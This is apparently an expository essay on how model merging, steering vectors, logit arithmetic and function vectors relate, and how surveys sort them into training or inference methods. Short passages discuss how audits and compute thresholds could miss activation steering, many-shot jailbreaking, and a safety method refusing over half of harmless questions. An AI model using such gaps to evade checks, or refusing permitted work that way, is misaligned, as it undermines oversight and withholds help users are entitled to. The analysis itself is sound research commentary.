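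Merging can involve gradient training too. AdaMerging, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradients to learn the scale λ for each task vector, or a separate λ for each layer. It runs the merged model on unlabelled test inputs and adjusts the scales to lower the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions. A prediction of 62% against 38% has an entropy of 0.66, while 90% against 10% has 0.33, so training favours the second. A model can be confidently wrong, so the method relies on lower-entropy predictions tending to be more accurate. AdaMerging trains far fewer parameters than LoRA, but it still trains them on data with a loss.

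HeRD-Merging also trains its corrections. "Merging" therefore refers to combining models' weights, whether arithmetic or gradient training determines how they are combined.

### Steering and merging during training

Developers can also add a steering vector during fine-tuning and remove it before deployment. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed this in their 2025 paper on persona vectors, which are contrastive steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. Fine-tuning on flawed data can give a model an unwanted trait. In preventative steering, the developer tries to avoid this by adding the vector for that same trait during fine-tuning.

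The vector is meant to reduce how much the weights change during training. Suppose a model's activation has a reading of 1 for sycophancy, and the training data pull it towards 4. Ordinary fine-tuning might change the weights until they produce a reading of 4. If the developer adds 2 during training, the weights need to add only another 1. Once the developer removes the vector, the reading falls to 2. In real training the effects don't add up so exactly, and a vector that is too strong could also suppress useful learning.

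Chen and colleagues applied a steering vector while training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on data that encouraged malice, sycophancy or hallucination. They reported that this limited the traits and lowered the models' MMLU scores less than steering against the traits after training. The vector acts on activations, but its purpose is to change the weights that training produces. This is not an inference-time method, because users receive a model with no steering.

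Merging can move into training in the same way. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, wanted to reduce the alignment tax. Merging the finished model with the version from before preference training recovered some general ability, but often lowered its scores for human preference. They therefore merged at every training step:

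new weights = old weights + (1 − α) × F(gradient update) + α × F(task vector)

The task vector here comes from supervised fine-tuning, α sets its weight, and F discards part of each change. Lu and colleagues' OnDARE optimiser discards changes at random, while OnTIES follows the rules of TIES-Merging. They first tried merging the full models at each step, but training was unstable, so they merge only the latest update with the task vector.

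They trained three models with DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs. The table shows the change in scores relative to ordinary DPO. "DARE afterwards" means merging once at the end. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use GPT-4 to judge how well answers match human preferences.

| Model | Method | Average of 12 benchmarks | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | DARE afterwards | +0.2 | +0.09 | −0.72 |
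| Qwen1.5-1.8B | OnDARE | +0.5 | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | DARE afterwards | +0.2 | −0.13 | −1.59 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | OnDARE | +1.1 | +0.12 | +0.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | DARE afterwards | +0.5 | +0.14 | +0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | OnDARE | +1.3 | +0.19 | +1.57 |

OnDARE did better than merging after training in every comparison, but the gains were small and depended on the training method. With IPO, a variant of DPO, OnDARE lowered the 7B model's benchmark average from 58.1 to 57.0.

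It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from merging. In a test on the smallest model, α = 5 × 10⁻⁷ gave the best benchmark average, and at that value even 1,000 steps would add at most 0.05% of the task vector. Some of the gain may come from discarding parts of the gradient updates. ChildTuning, an older method that does this without merging, raised Llama's AlpacaEval score by 1.04 points, about two-thirds of OnDARE's gain, but raised its benchmark average by only 0.2.

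Lu and colleagues also tried merging only once every K steps. This is online merging when K = 1 and an ordinary merge after training when K equals the total number of steps. As they increased K from 5 to 200, the smallest model's MT-Bench score fell towards that of ordinary DPO. No particular value of K marks the point where training ends and merging begins.

### Equal outputs and equal interventions

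One could object that, despite these identities, two edits with the same outputs can still differ in ways that matter to whoever runs the model. Ostermann and colleagues treat steering as a distinct kind of adaptation partly because an operator can reverse it without lasting effects on the model. They consider reversibility especially important in safety-critical settings, where someone may need to switch a change on or off quickly.

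The examples above support this reply. An operator who has added αv to a bias can subtract it again, but multiplying W by P loses information. A matrix with rows (5, 3) and (0, 1) would give the same PW, so nobody can recover W from PW alone. To undo the erasure, an operator who applies it while the model runs can stop applying it, while one who has replaced W with PW needs a copy of W.

A server can also apply a separate vector to one request and not the next, as it can with an adapter, but a bias applies to every request. This permanence can be an advantage when a developer publishes a model's weights and wants a concept to stay erased. Others can easily delete a separate erasure step, but to undo an edited matrix they would at least have to retrain the model or find the original weights.

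Suppose one company adds a steering vector while its model runs, and another stores the same vector as a bias. Their models give the same answers, apart from rounding. An auditor who checks only whether the weight file has changed would catch the second company and miss the first. A check on the amount of computation could miss both. Afdideh and colleagues describe European Commission guidelines that use a threshold of one-third of a model's original training computation to help decide when modifying it brings new legal obligations. They cite Hacker and Holweg, who argue that this threshold could miss activation steering because it can change behaviour substantially with almost no computation. Storing the vector as a bias takes hardly any more computation.

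## How these methods overlap with decoding and prompting

A steering vector can act as a bias in the weights. When added at the very end of the model, it can also act as a change to decoding, because the only step left is to multiply the activation *h* by the output matrix U, which gives one logit per token.

### Steering just before the logits

If an operator adds αv to *h* immediately before that multiplication, the logits become

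U(*h* + αv) = U*h* + αUv

U*h* is the original list of logits. αUv is a list of adjustments, one per token, and is the same for every prompt. Instead of changing the activation, the operator could compute this list once and add it to the logits at each step, with the same result. This is a simple form of decoding. Suppose "Call" and "Smash" both have a logit of 1, so each has a probability of 50%. If αUv is 1 for "Call" and 0 for "Smash", the logits become (2, 1) and the probabilities about 73% and 27%.

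Most logit adjustments, however, have no matching vector. If activations have 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, vectors can produce only a small fraction of the possible adjustments. A vector usually can't raise the logit for "Call" and leave the other 31,999 unchanged, because the logits of tokens with similar rows in U rise too.

In *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025) train a separate activation change for each of the three aims, apply all three at the final layer, and combine the resulting token distributions during decoding. In their equations, each change depends only on trained parameters, not on the prompt, so it amounts to a fixed logit adjustment. The distributions are combined by taking a weighted sum of log-probabilities, so if the weights sum to 1, the whole method reduces to one fixed list of logit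 adjustments. They report an average score of 56.5% on a Llama 2 model, compared with 55.1% for an earlier approach.

That reduction assumes nothing comes between the change and U. Most models normalise the activation there, dividing it by a measure of its size. In two dimensions, scaling (3, 4) to a length of 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Adding (3, 0) first gives (6, 4), which scales to (0.83, 0.55), so the second number falls even though the vector adds nothing to it. Adding the same vector to (30, 40) barely changes the scaled result, which is about (0.64, 0.77). Even one normalisation step therefore makes the effect depend on the activation, and therefore on the prompt.

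A vector added at an earlier layer also acts through non-linear feed-forward steps and attention. Adding one at "car" in a middle layer changes the keys and values that every later token attends to. A vector added after the last layer doesn't directly affect any other position, so it can influence the rest of the reply only by changing which token is chosen. Adding it to earlier prompt tokens at that point would do nothing. Herbster and colleagues' honesty steering lost much of its effect when they didn't steer the prompt tokens, so it can't be rewritten as a fixed logit adjustment.

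### Gradients at every token

The usual contrast between training and decoding also suggests that gradients belong to training. The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), an early way of steering activations, is a counterexample. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, leave the weights fixed but compute new gradients for each token:

1. The software runs the model on the text so far, and an attribute model scores how well the likely continuation fits a target, such as a topic or a positive tone.
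2. It computes how the score would respond to small changes in the cached keys and values, and moves them a short way in the direction that raises it. It repeats this 3 to 10 times, with a penalty for drifting from the original predictions.
3. It runs the model again with the altered cache and samples the next token.

The attribute model can be a small trained classifier or a list of words. With a list, the score is the logarithm of the words' total probability. This version is "training-free" in that it needs no training beyond that of the original language model, but it uses gradients throughout.

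PPLM also changes the decoding step. It samples from a mixture

probability ∝ (altered model's probability)^γ × (original model's probability)^(1−γ)

with γ usually between 0.8 and 0.95. A single method thus edits both activations and token probabilities.

Dathathri and colleagues tested the activation changes separately on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights. The table shows the percentage of texts that human annotators judged to have the right topic or sentiment:

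| Method | Topic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 11.1 | 19.3 |
| Choosing the best of several samples | 15.8 | 41.5 |
| Changing activations | 46.9 | 39.6 |
| Both | 51.7 | 73.7 |

Dathathri and colleagues conclude from the topic results that changing activations works better than reweighting the output, possibly in part because it also brought in related words that weren't on the list. For sentiment, choosing among samples worked about as well as changing activations, and annotators rated the chosen samples as more fluent (3.65 out of 5, against 2.79 for changing activations). Selection needs some good samples to choose from, and GPT-2 produced the right sentiment more often than the right topic.

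PPLM's gradients are slow to compute. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that PPLM took 25.39 seconds to generate a continuation of up to 20 tokens, compared with 0.094 seconds for GPT-2 alone. The paper calls PPLM a decoding-time method, although it works mainly by changing activations.

### Arithmetic on logits and on weights

Their own method, DExperts, changes only the logits. It uses an "expert" model trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text:

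new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

For detoxification, one helper was trained on non-toxic comments and the other on toxic ones, and both were used to guide GPT-2 Large. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52% to 13%, according to an automatic classifier. The difference was smaller in human comparisons, where annotators judged the guided text less toxic only about 10% more often than they judged it more toxic.

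Proxy tuning applies the same formula with α = 1 to imitate fine-tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, take a small model before and after tuning and add the difference in its logits to those of a larger, untuned model. In an invented version of the car example:

| Model | "Smash" | "Call" |
|---|---|---|
| Large, untuned | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Small, tuned | 1.0 | 2.3 |
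| Small, untuned | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Proxy-tuned result | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Tuning lowered "Smash" by 1.0 and raised "Call" by 0.5 in the small model, and the same changes give "Call" a probability of 73% in the large one. As *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) points out, the equation

tuned logits = base logits + (tuned logits − base logits)

is always true. The approximation comes from taking the bracket from a different, smaller pair of models.

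The researchers used Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights to guide one with 70 billion. On ToxiGen, which here measures how often answers are toxic, lower is better:

| Test | Large, untuned | Small, tuned | Large, proxy-tuned | Large, directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (instructions) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM (school maths) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
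| TruthfulQA (open answers) | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Proxy tuning closed 88.1% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models, averaged over these tests and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. This average overstates how close it comes to direct tuning on harder problems. In mathematics, it closed only about half the gap. The small tuned model alone also achieved much of the gain. On one coding test, the proxy-tuned 70B model scored 70.7, barely above the small coding model's 68.9 and far below the 89.2 from direct tuning.

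Task arithmetic also subtracts an untuned model from a tuned one and adds the difference elsewhere, but it works on weights. The two kinds of arithmetic agree if the logits are linear in the weights, meaning that each change in the weights adds the same amount to the logits whatever else has changed. Suppose instead that the logit of "Call" is *a* × *b*, and both weights are 1 in the base model. One team's tuning raises *a* to 3, and another's raises *b* to 2:

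- **Adding the logit differences:** 1 + (3 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 4
- **Adding the task vectors:** 3 × 2 = 6

The results differ because the two weights multiply each other, as weights in successive layers do. If both teams had changed only the output matrix, each logit would be linear in the changed weights, and the two kinds of arithmetic would give the same answer for any input.

Logit arithmetic can combine models of different sizes and structures, provided that they share a vocabulary. It also doesn't need the large model's weights. Liu and colleagues applied proxy tuning to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose weights were private, and raised its accuracy on recent news questions from 54.2% to 56.5%. But every model in the sum has to run for every token. DExperts took 0.334 seconds per continuation with its largest helpers, about three and a half times as long as GPT-2 alone, whereas a merged model runs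 at the same speed as the models it was made from.

### Imitating weaker or stronger preference training

Decoding-time realignment (DeRa) uses logit arithmetic to help find a good value for β, the training penalty on moving away from the reference model. This normally requires training several models with different values of β. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, train one and estimate what the others would have output.

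In the formula for the best solution to the RLHF objective, replacing β with β/λ raises e^(reward/β) to the power λ. As in DPO, the ratio of the aligned model's probability to the reference model's can stand in for the reward, which gives:

realigned probability ∝ reference probability × (aligned probability / reference probability)^λ

With λ = 0 this gives the reference model, with λ = 1 the aligned model, and with λ = 2 the model that half the penalty would have produced. The formula is exact if the aligned model is the true optimum and if it applies to whole answers. Real training only approaches the optimum, and nobody can sum over every possible answer. DeRa therefore applies the rule one token at a time, where it becomes

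new logits = λ × aligned logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits

This is the DExperts formula with the reference model as both base and anti-expert. Rewriting the rule in logits is exact, but going from whole answers to single tokens is not. Suppose there are only three possible answers to the question about the car:

| Answer | Reference | Aligned | Whole answers, λ = 2 | Token by token, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
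| "Call a locksmith" | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 45% |
| "Call a burglar" | 25% | 12.5% | 5.6% | 5% |
| "Wait for help" | 50% | 50% | 44.4% | 50% |

Both original models begin with "Wait" half the time, so mixing their first-token logits leaves that share at 50%. The formula for whole answers lowers it to 44.4%, because alignment has made answers that start with "Call" better on average.

The approximation seems good enough for tuning, since Liu and colleagues report that realigned models behaved much like retrained ones. When they asked a Zephyr model with 7 billion weights how to make a fake credit card, λ = 0 produced instructions, λ = 1 a refusal, and λ = 10 a less coherent refusal. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for decoding, so they suggest using DeRa to find a promising strength and then retraining with it. They also tried combining the weights instead of the logits,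 much as Hu and colleagues later did with Gemma. This avoided the extra time and memory but performed worse.

*DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the method to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps. The exact mixture is again impractical to compute, so *DeRaDiff* mixes the two models at each step.

### Turning examples into a vector

Prompting overlaps with steering because a prompt can affect later tokens only through the model's activations. Dathathri and colleagues chose to edit the cached keys and values because future predictions depend on earlier text only through them. An operator could save a prompt's keys and values, load them in place of the text and get the same continuation, as long as the token positions stay the same. Ostermann and colleagues still separate prompting from steering because a prompt changes the model's input and a steering vector changes its activations.

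That replacement is exact but large, since the cache holds vectors for every token at every layer. A function vector is an attempt to compress a prompt's examples into a single vector. If a prompt contains "hot: cold", "big: small" and "fast:", a capable model continues with "slow". Learning a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a representation of the task.

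*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) describes the procedure for function vectors and extends it to other kinds of task prompt. Researchers record each attention head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then shuffle the examples so they no longer demonstrate the task, replace one head's output at a time with its recorded average, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs from the heads that help most. Researchers add this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt without examples, such as "fast:".

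Todd and colleagues found that function vectors worked best in middle layers and could trigger a task even in ordinary text unlike the original prompts. Adding function vectors together could sometimes produce more complex tasks. Two similar methods appeared at about the same time, according to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026). In-context vectors also compress a few demonstrations into one vector, while "task vectors" come directly from the residual stream. These task vectors are activations, unlike the weight differences of the same name in task arithmetic.

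A function vector acts much like a steering vector made from examples, but it can't fully replace the examples. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective vectors came mostly from the colon just before the answer, and could not get function vectors to work at all on Gemma 3. When the original examples are in the prompt, the model can also look back at any of them while processing later tokens, but a single summed vector can't preserve all their details.

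### Prompts and steering on one scale

Examples and steering can still have similar effects on behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model both as changes to how strongly a language model "believes" that it should act out some concept, such as a narcissistic persona. Examples add evidence for the concept, while steering changes its prior probability, the starting point before any evidence. The two add up:

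log odds = *b* + *a* × steering strength + γ × N^(1−*d*)

N is the number of examples, and *a*, *b*, γ and *d* are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. Log odds of zero mean a probability of 50%. In an invented example, let *b* = −4, γ = 1 and *d* = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach 50%, because √16 = 4. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds cuts this to 4 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 36.

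The main tests of the formula used Llama-3.1-8B, with contrastive steering vectors, up to 128 examples and five personas that the model normally avoids. The model answered yes or no to whether it would say a given statement. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples it took to make the model switch to the persona, with a correlation of 0.97. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour. If the formula holds, a fixed amount of steering against the behaviour means the attacker needs more examples, but it doesn't block the attack.

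The vectors must have acted early enough for the remaining layers to turn a push towards the persona into whichever word the question required. A fixed vector added just before the output matrix would shift the log odds of "yes" against "no" by the same amount for every prompt. The additive pattern would then follow from algebra alone, but the shift would have helped on only half of the questions and hurt on the others, because "yes" fitted the persona for only half of them.

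The evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker than the correlations suggest. The formula describes average behaviour, and its four adjustable constants give it some freedom to fit smooth curves. Because the formula only adds its terms together, it would fit the same data if steering acted as a fixed amount of evidence and didn't change the prior. Bigelow and colleagues studied only choices between a concept and its opposite, and steering had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering towards sadness also affected a model's representation of anger, which a single scale can't capture.

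One of their side experiments fits poorly with the idea that a vector stores up evidence from examples. When they scaled steering vectors to the same length, those computed from several examples had a weaker effect than those computed from a single question. They have no explanation for this yet.

### Which cases are equivalent

When two methods are exactly equivalent, a developer can test one and rely on the results for the other, apart from rounding differences. In the other cases below, each method needs its own tests.

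| Methods compared | Relationship | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vector before the output matrix and fixed logit adjustment | Exact | No normalisation in between |
| Prompt and its saved keys and values | Exact | Same token positions |
| Task arithmetic and logit arithmetic | Exact in special cases | Logits must be linear in the changed weights |
| DeRa and retraining with another penalty | Approximate | Exact only for whole answers and perfect training |
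| Proxy tuning and direct tuning | Approximate | Assumes that tuning changes small and large models alike |
| Function vector and examples in a prompt | Analogous | Keeps the task but loses detail, and fails on some models |
| Steering at earlier layers and adding examples | Analogous | Similar average effects on two-way choices |

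## Where surveys with a training and inference split place these methods

A survey writer has to put each method under some heading, even when it overlaps with training, decoding and prompting. The choice mostly depends on which feature the writer considers first. A steering vector belongs with decoding if the writer starts with when it is applied, but it may belong with training if the writer starts with how it was made, because some developers learn their vectors by gradient descent.

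### Four surveys side by side

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, by Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), covers methods that don't change the model's parameters and sorts them by whether they act before, during or after decoding. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, by Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), reviews ways to adapt a model to particular users or groups. It keeps the usual training and inference categories and adds a third, user modelling, which means predicting how a user will behave.

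*Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 230 papers about safety, privacy, fairness and factual accuracy. It classifies all the methods it covers as inference-time and groups them by whether the control sits around the model, inside it or across several models. *A Survey on LLM Inference-Time Self-Improvement* (Dong, Teleki and Caverlee, 2024) covers ways to improve the output of a model with frozen parameters. It groups them by whether the model works alone, with extra context or with help from another model.

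| Survey | Main categories | Steering | Adapters | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Before, during and after decoding (all training-free) | Mostly during decoding | Fine-tuning, so outside the survey's scope | No heading, but one weight-difference method appears among the steering methods |
| Xie and colleagues | Training-time, inference-time, user modelling | Training-time | Training-time | No heading, but one merging paper appears as a source of data and evaluation |
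| Bai and colleagues | External controls, internal manipulations, system-level orchestration (all inference-time) | Internal manipulations | No heading | No heading |
| Dong and colleagues | Independent, context-aware, model-aided (all inference-time) | No steering vectors, but related edits count as decoding | Fine-tuning, as a contrast in an appendix | Absent |

In surveys that split methods into training and inference, steering appears on both sides and adapters appear only under training. None of these surveys has a heading for merging.

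Welleck and colleagues organise their survey around token-level generation, meta-generation (procedures that call a model many times, such as best-of-N) and efficient generation. These headings describe what someone does with a finished model, which could be a steered, adapted or merged one, so the survey doesn't have to place these methods under training or inference.

### Why steering appears on both sides

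Bai and colleagues count steering as inference-time because it acts while the model runs and requires little. The contrastive recipe adds no trainable parameters and needs only a vector addition. Pan and colleagues put most steering methods in their middle group because these methods act during decoding.

That placement could mislead readers about how steering works. Pan and colleagues introduce the middle group as methods that adjust token selection. This describes ARGS and other guided decoding well, but a vector added at an earlier layer affects much more than token selection.

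The subheadings also separate methods that have a lot in common. Edits to activations appear in four places:

- Under "hidden states adjustment", two methods for models that handle images move activations back towards the region where the language model's safety training works.
- Under "guidance-based" methods, several papers add vectors to activations. ARGS, which doesn't edit activations, has the same heading.
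- Under "dynamic search strategy", a method called PAS looks for a direction and a distance by which to shift activations, so that the model matches a person's traits.
- Under "enhanced prompt strategy", in the group that acts before decoding, a method called PICA extracts a vector from examples in a prompt and then uses it in their place.

PICA is probably classified where it is because its vector comes from a prompt, but the vector acts during generation, like the others. A reader comparing steering methods would have to collect them from all four places.

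Xie and colleagues put steering vectors on the training side. They offer a decision tree, which they describe as over-simplified, with two questions:

1. Does the developer have feedback from users? If not, the developer can model the users instead.
2. If there is feedback, will the developer fine-tune on it? If so, the method is training-time, and if not, it is inference-time.

Their example of steering is a 2024 method by Yuanpu Cao and colleagues, which trains a vector on preference data. They list it under "user-specific parameters", along with adapters that store one person's habits. "Parameters" here means any numbers that a developer trains and stores for a user, including numbers outside the model's original weights.

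Suppose a company has 200 pairs of replies and a record of which reply in each pair a customer, Ana, preferred. One engineer computes a contrastive vector from the preferred and rejected replies. Another uses gradient training to find a vector that makes Ana's preferred replies more probable. The server adds either vector to the activations in the same way. The second question in the decision tree puts the two vectors in different categories, but sorting by when the vector acts puts them together, and Bai and colleagues explicitly include directions found by optimisation.

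Both choices are reasonable. The training label helps the company see whether it has to run an optimiser, while the inference label is more useful to whoever operates the server, since both vectors place the same demands on it.

Xie and colleagues treat prompts the same way. They classify an ordinary written prompt as inference-time, but a soft prompt, a sequence of trained vectors that replaces words, as training-time. They are less consistent about methods that combine several models. One method mixes the outputs of expert models using a small trained controller, which adjusts the token predictions for each user, and they classify it as training-time. MOD takes a weighted sum of several models' predictions, and they classify it as inference-time. The trained controller could explain the difference, but they also classify reward-guided decoding as inference-time, although it relies on a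 trained reward model.

The survey's third category covers what developers can do without feedback on preferences, such as giving a chatbot a memory for personal facts. It isn't a third stage alongside training and inference. A chatbot can use such a memory by adding the facts to its prompt, which would make the method inference-time under the survey's other heading. The first question in the survey's tree is about the available data, and only the second is about training.

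Dong and colleagues don't cover steering vectors, but they classify methods that work inside a model's layers as "model-level decoding". One such method activates neurons linked to a particular language, which makes the model more likely to write in that language. Another removes attention heads that lead the model to copy wrong answers from its prompt. Neither method, however, changes how the software picks a token from the final probabilities. Bai and colleagues classify the removal of attention heads as pruning, which they treat as an internal manipulation, separate from decoding.

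### Why adapters stay with training

The surveys that mention adapters all classify them as training methods because fine-tuning produces them, even though a server can attach an adapter to a single request.

Dong and colleagues separate LoRA and related methods from the ones they review because adapters still need a dataset and developers need access to the model's parameters. Pan and colleagues accept that adapters let fine-tuning use far fewer resources, but they raise the same two objections and add that adapters take up more storage than training-free methods.

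These reasons are true of adapters, but they don't separate adapters from the methods on the other side:

- **Data:** Contrastive steering vectors and trained reward models depend on data too.
- **Access:** Steering requires access to activations. Pan and colleagues themselves mark every group of methods that act during decoding as unusable with closed models.
- **Storage:** A steering vector is smaller than an adapter, but a reward model or a second language model can be many times larger. Pan and colleagues still rate methods that compare two models' logits as efficient in storage. These include DeRa, which keeps two full models in memory.

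An ordinary adapter differs from a contrastive vector in that it is trained with gradients. A survey could classify methods by this difference, but it would then have to move trained steering vectors to the training side, as Xie and colleagues do.

The boundary is harder to defend when the edit to activations is low-rank. Bai and colleagues include extensions of steering that replace the activation *h* with W*h* + *b*, where W and *b* form a low-rank "steering operator". This is close to ReFT, which trains a similar edit with gradients. A method like ReFT could therefore count as representation engineering in Bai and colleagues' scheme, and so as inference-time control, while the scheme has no category for LoRA, the counterpart of ReFT for weights.

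### Merging without a heading

Merging is easy to overlook because most surveys start from either a training method or a frozen model, and merging uses neither. Two of the four surveys cite merging papers but have no category for merging.

*Personalized Soups*, a 2023 paper by Jang and colleagues, merges the parameters of models trained for different preferences. Xie and colleagues' survey on personalised alignment cites it for its dataset, in which a model answers the same prompts in contrasting styles, and for its way of scoring each style separately. The survey doesn't include merging in its list of techniques, though the method seems an obvious candidate.

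Pan and colleagues include Chat Vector, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024, in a list of papers that "extract guidance vectors to adjust the activation states" of a model. Chat Vector is a form of task arithmetic, so it edits weights rather than activations. It takes the task vector from a pretrained model to its chat version and adds it to a model that has had further pretraining in another language. The shared word "vector" may have caused the mix-up. Chat Vector should not be in the survey, because Pan and colleagues' own definition excludes methods that modify parameters.

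One could argue that adding a chat vector counts as "training-free" because it takes no gradient steps. The survey's title suggests that meaning, but its definition requires the weights to stay the same. The two meanings classify most methods the same way, but they disagree on merging, which changes the weights without gradient steps.

On their project page, Bai and colleagues describe inference-time methods as acting on the process of generation "rather than on the parameters". However, one of their seven categories is pruning, which changes the parameters by removing weights, neurons or attention heads after training. They justify including it as structural control over behaviour, since removing a component changes the paths by which the model produces its output.

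If a developer prunes the second weight of the tiny mathematics model from the merging example, the weights change from (1.4, 1.9) to (1.4, 0). Like averaging, this is a lasting change to the weights, made by arithmetic before the model runs. The answers to all four questions are therefore the same for pruning and merging, so there is no clear reason to classify one as inference-time control and not the other.

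Bai and colleagues describe pruning to reduce bias as "adjacent" to inference-time methods, and say that most pruning for privacy changes the model before deployment. But some of their examples act at run time. SafePTR, for instance, removes harmful tokens at vulnerable layers as the model processes an input, and restores harmless features at later layers. They therefore use "pruning" for both temporary and permanent changes. They also say that training-time and inference-time methods differ in how persistent they are, which would put permanent pruning on the training side.

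Dong and colleagues' definition would clearly exclude merging, because it requires the original model's parameters to stay frozen. But a developer who reads these surveys to learn how to change a model without training it could miss merging, even if suitable fine-tuned models are free to download.

### The same method under opposite labels

Surveys can also disagree about a single method. SafeDecoding, a 2024 defence against jailbreaks, combines the next-token probabilities of the original model with those of an expert model that has had extra safety training. Dong and colleagues list it under inference-time methods that use an expert, and Bai and colleagues under decoding. Pan and colleagues use it to represent fine-tuning in an experiment comparing fine-tuning with training-free alignment.

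They ran the experiment on the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, choosing one method for each of their three stages. URIAL is a prompt with three examples. SCANS is a steering method. RA-LLM randomly drops parts of the user's request as part of a check for attacks. The tests were 456 harmful requests from AdvBench, 500 adversarial attacks from SafeEdit and 753 harmless questions from TruthfulQA. All figures are percentages:

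| Method | Label in the survey | AdvBench: safe responses | SafeEdit: safe responses | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.78 | 37.60 | 5.05 |
| SafeDecoding | Fine-tuning | 100.00 | 94.60 | 54.44 |
| URIAL | Before decoding | 99.34 | 66.60 | 15.94 |
| SCANS | During decoding | 99.34 | 97.80 | 0.80 |
| RA-LLM | After decoding | 100.00 | 98.00 | 36.12 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that training-free methods can match or beat fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning does the most damage to what a model knows. The first conclusion is reasonable for these particular methods. The second relies entirely on SafeDecoding, which refused more than half of the harmless questions. If SafeDecoding is classified as decoding, as it is in the other two surveys, the experiment has no fine-tuning method to which that damage can be attributed.

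Refusals are also a poor measure of lost knowledge, since a model may decline questions it could answer correctly. A keyword search identified the refusals, so an answer that contained an apology could have counted as one. The steering method, SCANS, also had an advantage, because its developers designed it to reduce exaggerated caution and Pan and colleagues took two of their three datasets from the SCANS paper. Steering did very well here, but results from one method on one model can't show that the whole category is better.

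"Training-free" also describes only what the researchers added. Their starting chat model had already had safety training and, on its own, gave safe responses to nearly all the AdvBench requests. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that training-free methods may need an already fine-tuned base model.

### Training that the label leaves out

SafeDecoding is hard to place because someone has to train its expert model. Many methods on the inference side have a similar dependence:

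- Aligner, which Pan and colleagues list as a training-free method that acts after decoding, trains a separate model to turn first answers into better ones.
- Controlled Decoding, which Dong and colleagues include, uses a trained scorer to judge partly written answers.
- HarmAug, which Pan and colleagues cite as a cheaper way to detect harmful prompts, trains a small safety classifier to copy a larger one.

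In all three cases, one can defend the surveys' placement on the grounds that the main language model stays frozen, which is at least a consistent rule. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, moving a method to a new subject often requires a new expert model or more fine-tuning.

In-context knowledge unlearning is classed as an inference-time method even though it requires some training. The user puts a pair of special markers around the information that the model should treat as forgotten, and the developer has to fine-tune the model once beforehand to recognise them. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts inference-time unlearning with methods that modify the original model's parameters. It puts this method on the inference side, on the grounds that it remains fundamentally an in-context approach despite the one-time training. Bai and colleagues also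 class it as inference-time unlearning, which they describe as working without rewriting parameters.

The choice makes sense from a user's point of view, because the user can name new information to forget in each prompt without further training. But the same reasoning would make many other methods count as inference-time. Instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to written instructions, and the user then supplies a new one each time. If a single round of training doesn't count when its purpose is to make the model controllable later, instruction tuning could be inference-time too. Xie and colleagues take the opposite view in a similar case, classifying models trained to adapt to a user's values as training-time even though the user states those values in the prompt.

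### The best case for two groups

The two-way division persists despite all this because developers have to decide early on whether they need a training pipeline. Fine-tuning a model requires collecting data, obtaining the weights, running gradient training and testing the result, and a team can skip most of this work if it writes a better prompt instead. The decision tree of Xie and colleagues is crude, but it places the question of fine-tuning at the point where the answer changes what the team does next.

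Pan and colleagues list five situations that favour training-free methods: a team has little computing power or data, lacks access to the weights, is short of time, worries about damaging the model's knowledge, or mainly wants to change its tone and manners. Dong and colleagues add that a helpful model can be easier to obtain than a suitable dataset. For a small company using a closed model through an API, these considerations probably matter more than whether a steering vector is mathematically equivalent to a bias.

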